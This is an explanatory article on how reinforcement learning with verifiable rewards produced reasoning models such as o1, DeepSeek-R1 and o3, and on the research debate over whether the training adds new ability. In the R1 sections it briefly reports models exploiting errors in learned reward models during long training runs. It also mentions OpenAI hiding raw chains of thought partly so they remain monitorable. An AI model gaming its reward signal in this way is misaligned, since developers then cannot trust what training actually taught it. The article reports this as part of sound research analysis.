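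If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The standard deviation is also zero, so later users of the method, such as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that leaves such groups out. Researchers disagree about whether learning nothing from problems the model always gets wrong limits the method to abilities the model already has.

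With more attempts at a problem, the model is less likely to get no training signal from it. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 47% chance in 64, the number Shao and colleagues used. Sampling therefore takes up a large part of the computation in training as well as in answering.

STaR gives every right answer the same weight and discards the wrong ones. GRPO extended this approach by learning from the wrong answers too. Shao and colleagues compared training methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model did better when it learned from samples it generated during training than from samples generated by the starting model, though the difference appeared only later in training. GRPO did better than training only on right answers, and it did best when it rewarded individual steps.

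The main run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions of the kind found in GSM8K and MATH. GRPO raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The model also gained four points on a Chinese benchmark that was not part of this training. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so this was not yet reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the strict sense.

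The five-point gain on MATH from reinforcement learning was modest. A majority vote over 64 answers from the finished model added another nine points, for a score of 60.9%, so elicitation still raised the score more than reinforcement learning had. Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority vote but not its pass@k. Most of DeepSeekMath's strength came from an earlier stage, when the base model trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 36.2% on MATH, more than the largest Minerva, which had 77 times as many parameters.

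### Inference compute

Until 2024, researchers mostly treated repeated sampling as a way to raise a given model's score. Two papers from the summer of that year examined how far it could replace a larger model.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024), Brown and colleagues measured pass@k over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. It kept rising, often by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Tests can show whether a bug is fixed, so a system can use these extra successes. Where no such check existed, choosing answers by majority vote or with a reward model stopped improving results after a few hundred samples, the same limit that Cobbe and colleagues had found in 2021.

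In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (August 2024), Snell and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute on MATH problems. They compared searching among solutions with a process reward model and having a model revise its own answers, and found that the best choice depended on how hard the problem was. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual approach of picking the best of many samples while using about a quarter of the computation. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, the small model with extra inference compute could also beat a model 14 times as large given the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped little, and using a larger model worked better.

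These results gave developers a reason to train models to produce long answers. If computation at the time of answering can substitute for model size, developers benefit from a model that uses that computation well. Training methods like STaR and GRPO make each attempt more likely to succeed, and the gain from further attempts depends on that likelihood.

### What an outsider could have foreseen by August 2024

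Most of the ingredients of a reasoning model were public before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Researchers had shown that models could learn to write useful chains of thought, that they could be trained to do this using only final answers, and that the training worked far better on a stronger base model. GRPO had reduced the compute this training needed. Lightman and colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in print what the company might do next. People outside the large companies could follow this work. For example, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* described both verifiers and process supervision in December 2023.

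On this evidence, someone could reasonably have predicted that a leading company would soon use reinforcement learning to train a large model to reason. Reasoning models were the next step in a published series, which is strong evidence that they weren't a break from earlier work. It would have been much harder to predict how far the scores would rise.

An outsider extrapolating from the published results would have expected reinforcement learning to add a few points. It had added five to DeepSeekMath's score on MATH and less than two to the best system of Uesato and colleagues. Rewarding steps had beaten rewarding answers in the most prominent experiments, so a careful reader would probably have expected process supervision to win, but R1 later relied mainly on automatic checks of the final answer. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists other candidates, such as V-STaR, which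 also used the wrong solutions to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR, which trained a model to write a short rationale at every token of ordinary text. By January 2025, when *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) built on STaR to propose training in broader reasoning strategies, it was much easier to see which of these ideas had mattered.

One thing still missing from the published record was evidence from large models. STaR had used a model with 6 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath had used one with 7 billion, so neither paper could show what the same training would do to a model of GPT-4's class.

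The other was length. Shao and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. That is enough for a tidy solution, but leaves little room to try an approach, find that it fails and start on another. Cobbe and colleagues had written in 2021 that models like theirs "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", and a solution that went wrong early rarely recovered. Sampling a hundred separate solutions makes this less of a problem, but none of them can use what the others found. In a single long chain, later steps can build on earlier ones, including the failures. Snell and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned a model to revise its previous attempts. But nobody had yet published evidence that reinforcement learning alone would teach a model to catch its own mistakes, or that accuracy would keep rising as a chain of thought grew to many thousands of tokens.

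## What did o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the models after them show?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a large model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that o1 had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. Customers could use an early version, o1-preview, straight away.

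### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI compared both versions with GPT-4o, its flagship model until then. AIME is a 15-question math exam for top high-school students in the United States. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors much as chess players are rated. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
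|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o ranked ahead of 11% of human competitors by Codeforces rating, and o1 ranked ahead of 89%. On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for the comparison.

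The gains were uneven. On GPQA, o1 gained 33 points in physics but less than eight in biology. Scores on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, hardly changed. Human trainers preferred o1-preview's answers by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting had shown a similar pattern in 2022, when it helped most on problems with many steps.

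OpenAI generally tested o1 with the maximum inference compute, so the two models in the table also differ in how much compute they used. Sampling many answers still improved o1's results. With 1,000 answers per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93% on AIME. A version with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when allowed 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, when allowed 10,000.

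OpenAI withheld most of what another developer would need to repeat the work, including the training data, the details of the algorithm and the amount of compute. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. Its reasons included protecting its competitive advantage and being able to monitor chains of thought that it had not trained to look acceptable. Outsiders had to guess at the method. A week later, Friedland (2024) reported in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that observers thought OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, in line with its 2023 work on process supervision.

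### How to read the compute plots

The announcement contains two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. One shows accuracy against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other shows it against inference compute. The compute axes are logarithmic, which means that each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. In both plots accuracy rises fairly steadily, so over the range shown

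$$A \approx a + b \log_{10} C$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $a$ sets the height of the line and $b$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

Suppose a model scores 40% and $b$ is 15. Ten times the compute raises the score to 55%, and a hundred times raises it to 70%. If the starting amount is one unit, the first 15 points require nine more units and the next 15 require another 90. The gains stay regular only if the developer can keep multiplying the compute. The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI gave no figures for the compute, so an outsider could not work out how much the next ten points would need.

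Each plot shows a single method at different settings. A smooth curve helps a developer predict what more of the same method will bring, but GPT-4o is not on either curve, so the plots don't show how far above the old method the new one starts. A company also moves along the training curve in private and chooses when to release the result. Customers saw GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview in September, but none of the stages of training in between.

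The new training also made inference compute more useful. Epoch AI pointed out in early 2025 that models such as the original GPT-4 improved little when users simply asked them to think for longer. Similarly, voting among 64 answers instead of giving one added only four points to GPT-4o's AIME score, compared with twelve for o1-preview. Reinforcement learning had raised the starting score and, at least on this exam, the gain from further computation.

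### R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that scored close to o1, and explained how it had made the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* later that year. The paper first describes a simpler model, R1-Zero, which is the better test of what reinforcement learning can do alone.

DeepSeek started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. The researchers did not fine-tune it on worked solutions first. Their procedure was short:

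1. A fixed prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It gives no advice on how to reason.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
3. A program checks the final answers, by comparing them with known answers or by running the model's code against tests. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does using the markers properly.
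4. GRPO makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

The run took 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million responses. This was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the strict sense. Guo and colleagues didn't use learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them took a lot of compute. They also left out mathematical proofs, which a program can't easily mark.

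R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, the model soon solved more than 90% of the easier problems, and its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length.

Part of the curve reflects the researchers' decision to raise the limit on response length. For the first 8,200 steps, they limited each response to 32,768 tokens, already 32 times the limit in the DeepSeekMath experiments. They then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

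Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 specialised chips. Its AIME score rose by 62 points in that time. Most of the gain was gradual over those eight days, but it would look like a sudden jump on a chart that measures progress in months or years.

The reasoning training was also cheap. Guo and colleagues estimated that R1-Zero cost \$202,000 and that R1-Zero and R1 together cost \$294,000, at a rental price of \$2 per chip per hour. These figures exclude the base model and the trial runs on a smaller model. Before DeepSeek published them, Epoch AI had cited an estimate of about \$1 million for R1's reinforcement learning and contrasted it with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spent on pre-training a single model. DeepSeek spent much more on the base model than on turning it into a reasoning model.

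### The "aha moment"

The best-known part of the paper is a response from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which stopped partway through solving the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the beginning. Guo and colleagues also use "aha moment" for a wider change, a sudden increase in how often the model wrote "wait" while reconsidering its work. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. They take this as a sign that the model had discovered a new way of reasoning without anyone teaching it.

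The evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. In the published excerpt, the model restarts by squaring both sides, as it did the first time. The excerpt ends before any answer, so a reader can't tell whether the interruption helped.

Counting words has problems too. The surge in "wait" came at about the time Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit, so the extra room may have contributed. They also found that ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", became five to seven times as common over the run, but the responses also grew several times longer. Unless the count was adjusted for length, it could have risen even if the model reconsidered its work no more often per page.

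Guo and colleagues say the base model had already seen many examples of written reasoning, because its pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these on purpose, but the base model may have learned from them. R1-Zero may therefore have learned when to use a habit it had already picked up, which would still be useful, rather than discovering a new one.

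DeepSeek also deliberately gave the finished R1's chains of thought a conversational, first-person style because users found it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects choices their team made and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. These doubts concern how R1-Zero achieved its scores and whether anything happened suddenly during training, not the scores themselves.

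### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, wrote answers that were hard to read and did poorly on ordinary requests. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

The first stage was fine-tuning on thousands of long chains of thought. R1-Zero generated the originals, and the researchers kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators and another model then rewrote them in a more natural style. The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning covered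 both reasoning and general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 (after stage 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
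| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

On AIME, the three later stages did little more than recover the points lost in the first, and R1 stayed below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. The extra stages mostly made the model better at programming and much easier to use. In the last stage, DeepSeek needed learned reward models after all for general requests, because no program can grade an essay. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the model to exploit their errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that learned rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

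R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. It was four points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond and almost level on Codeforces. About four months after OpenAI announced o1, a competitor with a strong base model had come close to its results without needing whatever OpenAI had kept secret.

How much R1 gained depends on the comparison. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model made from the same base model as R1, scored 39.2%. R1's gain was therefore 70 points over GPT-4o but 41 over V3. V3's score may have been inflated by test questions in its training data. Guo and colleagues removed text that closely matched such questions, but say that their method could miss paraphrases. On the 2025 exam, held after training, V3 solved only 3.3 of the 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3, so the gap widened to 53 points. The two exams may differ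 in difficulty, but the large gain from reasoning did not depend on R1 having seen the questions.

The gain on software engineering was small, while the gain on competition mathematics was very large. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for V3 and 48.9% for o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better than all three, with 50.8%. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing a bug fix takes a long time.

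Greater inference compute alone does not explain why R1 did better than GPT-4o at mathematics. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though they used about 11,400 tokens in total, more than R1's average. Guo and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o generating each answer independently.

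DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It fine-tuned openly available models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the smallest scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. In 2022, models with a few billion parameters had mostly done worse when prompted to write out steps. The smallest distilled model was far behind GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, at 33.8% against 49.9%, perhaps because it lacked scientific knowledge that imitating R1's reasoning could not supply.

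Guo and colleagues found that for small models, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit without repeating the reinforcement learning that produced it. Once a developer had shared one large model that could reason at length, the ability could spread much faster than it had developed.

### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

The strongest claim of a sudden jump came from a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet had designed its coloured-grid puzzles to measure whether a system can handle tasks unlike those it has seen before. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done very badly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

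On 20 December 2024, Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 75.7% at one level of compute and 87.5% at a much higher one. He called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and argued that larger versions of GPT-4 could never have achieved it.

AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of about 56 years. Scores had risen five points in four years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the 70.7-point gain from GPT-4o to o3's lower score would have taken almost 57 years, from which the formula subtracts the seven months that had passed. But the rate is a poor baseline because it comes from only two scores, the earlier of which is zero.

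o3's gain is smaller when measured from other baselines. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a repost of a press report, o1 had already scored up to 32%, and a system that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search over candidate programs had reached 53%. o3's lower score was about 23 points above that system's. ARC Prize also mentions that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its own contest could reach 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. The o3 result was still remarkable for a general-purpose model, but specialised systems had already achieved part of the rise from 5%.

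The higher score took about 172 times as much compute and was 11.8 points better, a gain of roughly 1.6 points for each doubling. OpenAI had o3 answer each puzzle six times in the low-compute setting and 1,024 times in the high-compute one. Dividing the published token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer chains of thought.

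At a later assumed price of \$80 per million tokens, the two settings cost about \$27 and \$4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about \$5 to solve one. The price estimates have changed since the announcement. Willison (2024) recorded \$6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, but the same run would cost about \$8,900 at the later price.

Comparing o3 to GPT-4o also can't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning in general and how much from practice on this kind of puzzle. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, and early results suggested it might score below 30% on the next version of the test.

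Chollet's explanation of o3 went further than his data. He suggested that o3 searches among possible chains of thought with the help of a second model that evaluates them, though he said this was speculation. He also wrote that o3 relied on chains labelled by human experts, and that its success showed that "architecture is everything". R1-Zero reached o1's level on AIME with the same architecture as its base model, without a second model to evaluate its reasoning and without learning from human-labelled chains. This doesn't reveal how o3 worked, but it shows that a large gain in reasoning is possible without the features Chollet described. His other claim, that scaling up the old approach would not have been enough, fits the evidence better, since GPT-4o gained little from voting.

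When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this model was a different version from the one tested in December. Customers never received the system that scored 75.7% and 87.5%, so on a chart those scores belong at December 2024, separate from the released model's results.

Epoch AI, by contrast, argued in early 2025 that reasoning models continue a series of innovations, each of which enabled AI to do some new tasks without transforming the whole field. It expected them to excel where a program can easily check the answer, as in mathematics, and to progress more slowly on most paid work. Both views could be right, because Chollet was describing a sudden improvement on one test that had resisted language models for years, while Epoch AI was describing AI's usefulness across the economy.

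### How reasoning became the default

Within a year of o1-preview, long chains of thought had gone from a separate product to a normal part of leading models:

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Customers could use a model trained to reason at length |
| December 2024 | o3 preview (OpenAI) | Test results came out, but the model was not yet on sale |
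| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) and Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Two Chinese companies published their training methods |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Users could switch long reasoning on or off within one model |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | The released version went on sale |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The system could decide for itself when to reason at length |

Users of the leading models of 2026 can often choose how much reasoning goes into an answer. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini from its service for developers and marked o1 as deprecated.

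Switchable reasoning made it easier to compare the same model's performance with and without a long chain of thought. But turning off the reasoning doesn't undo the training. Even models that answer without long reasoning may have learned from the outputs of models that use it. Epoch AI suspected this of the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 because it did so well on the 2025 AIME.

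## Did reinforcement learning add new ability or draw out what was there?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The scores don't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or only became reliable on problems its base model could already solve occasionally. If it only became reliable, then reinforcement learning is, like prompting, a way to elicit existing ability, and the gains should run out once developers have elicited all the ability in a base model. New ability would mean that developers have a new source of progress alongside larger models and more data.

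### How pass@k curves can cross

Most researchers have tackled this question with pass@k. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the share of $N$ problems it can be expected to solve at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is about 99.4%, because 256 failures in a row are very unlikely. Suppose training then produces a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 70% however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 60 attempts because it still has a chance on the problems the trained model never solves.

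Researchers use pass@256 to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. A high score is not much use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right.

### The case that training adds nothing new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The six benchmarks included GSM8K, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

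With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On a benchmark of science and mathematics questions from the Minerva project, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for their AIME results, led their base models by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern. The programming result matters because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

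The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

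| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, while pass@256, the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts, stayed level and then fell. This is stronger evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve than that it narrowed that range. After 150 steps, pass@256 was within about a point of the base model's on both tests, and slightly higher on MATH-500. Six reinforcement learning algorithms ended between 67.0% and 69.7% on the Omni-MATH test. Pass@256 fell clearly only with longer training on the same 2,000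 problems.

Part of the loss comes from the trained model's answers becoming more alike. When Yue and colleagues made its sampling random enough to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better but still trailed at large $k$.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's chains of thought clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can show when a model has gained new ability. The distilled model learned from a stronger model, whereas GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model itself produces, and it gets no signal from a problem the model always fails.

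### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can solve some problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses on each problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. The same was true of five out of six such problems on AIME 2024, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge. These checks show that the base model's successes were not all luck, though the AIME result rests on only six problems.

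Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replaced pass@k with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were hundreds of thousands of chains, too many to check by hand, so they used a small reasoning model distilled from a later version of R1 to check each one several times.

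They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, both sets of competition problems for which the base model soon found sound solutions, and not at all on the Minerva questions, many of which are about physics.

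Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of sampled chains that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for a faulty chain, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of samples, the average GRPO advantage of a sound chain is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

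and that of a faulty chain is $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. Suppose a fifth of the chains are sound, sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty ones 10%. The advantages are then about +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes sound chains more likely although no one has checked a single step.

The calculation depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. If a shortcut gives the right answer as often as real working does, training doesn't favour the working. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found signs of this when they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its chains of thought short at each point and measured how much the predicted answer changed. On 19 of the 40 puzzles, the answer depended less on the chain after training than before. Where it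 barely depended on the chain after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The answer reliably came to depend more on the chain only where accuracy had risen by over 50 points.

AIME problems are much harder to answer without working through them, so this result doesn't overturn the AIME comparison. But it does mean that the reward doesn't automatically improve reasoning. The judge is another weak point, because it was itself a reasoning model and may have been more likely to pass the full, explicit chains that such models write than a base model's terser ones. Even if its verdicts were right, a gap at 1,024 attempts shows that sound solutions were rare in the base model, not that they were absent.

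### Longer training on more kinds of problem

Another reply is that the open models had too little training, on too narrow a set of problems, to discover anything. ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, made this argument. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after long training but also acknowledged some loss by pass@k. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run, which took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 chips, for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers changed the data and reset parts of the process between stages. They started from a model distilled from R1, so any gain was in addition to what that model had already learned from R1.

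*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested the Guru models, which were trained on several subjects. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model's curve overtook the trained model's, as in the earlier work, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. Size can't be the whole explanation, since DAPO-32B is just as large and its base model overtook it on AIME 2024. The wider range of training problems may have helped. But the researchers also found that training on other subjects could raise mathematics scores, and took this as a sign that the gains in mathematics mostly drew on the base model.

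More training alone is not enough, because pass@256 kept falling as training continued in the Omni-MATH experiment. The effect of longer training on varied problems is still unsettled, since the favourable results come from a few models that differ in starting point, data and size all at once.

### Simple skills combined into new ones

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment, suggests how training could extend a model's range without rewarding it for any problem beyond that range. The paper starts from the fact that when a solution takes several independent steps, the chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training on single steps raises each to 70%, the model solves the whole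 problem about 17% of the time, roughly 70 times as often.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented puzzles that could not have been in any model's training data. One is based on the Enigma cipher machine. Each state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters position by position, with A as 0 and the alphabet starting again after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. Others use the moves of a Rubik's cube, sequences of knitting stitches that can cancel out, and numbers written in a letter code. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations, which had never appeared in training.

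Before training, the models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. Success on the long problems also closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Both results fit the explanation that reliable steps make long solutions possible.

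It is less clear that the starting models were incapable of solving these problems. The researchers themselves say that 128 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Their own example of a problem out of reach has a 0.24% chance of being solved on each attempt, which would yield at least one success in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. The experiment shows that training on easier problems made practically unsolvable ones routinely solvable, but whether the starting models' success rate appears to be zero depends on how many attempts are sampled.

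Llama and Gemma models also lost accuracy on single operations they had done well before training, while Qwen models mostly kept theirs. The reward is an average over all problems, so training can raise it even if the model gets worse at a few.

### Rewards that contain no information

Some of the most striking evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability comes from training with rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports the best-known result. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards apparently required no information about which answers were correct.

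The effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse. The effect also depended on the test, since most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

One explanation concerns clipping, the rule that keeps each update small. Random rewards should push the model equally in all directions, but clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helps it in mathematics. Strengthening a less useful habit in another model would not help.

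Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark whose problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

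The third explanation is that a strong enough model can benefit whatever its family. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains on models other than Qwen. Differences between experiments make it hard to choose among the three explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that only some prompts tell the model to put its final answer in a box, where the checking program looks for it. Such differences in wording can substantially change the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models. Kojima and colleagues had met the same problem in 2022, when most of an apparent gain on StrategyQA came from a badly worded baseline.

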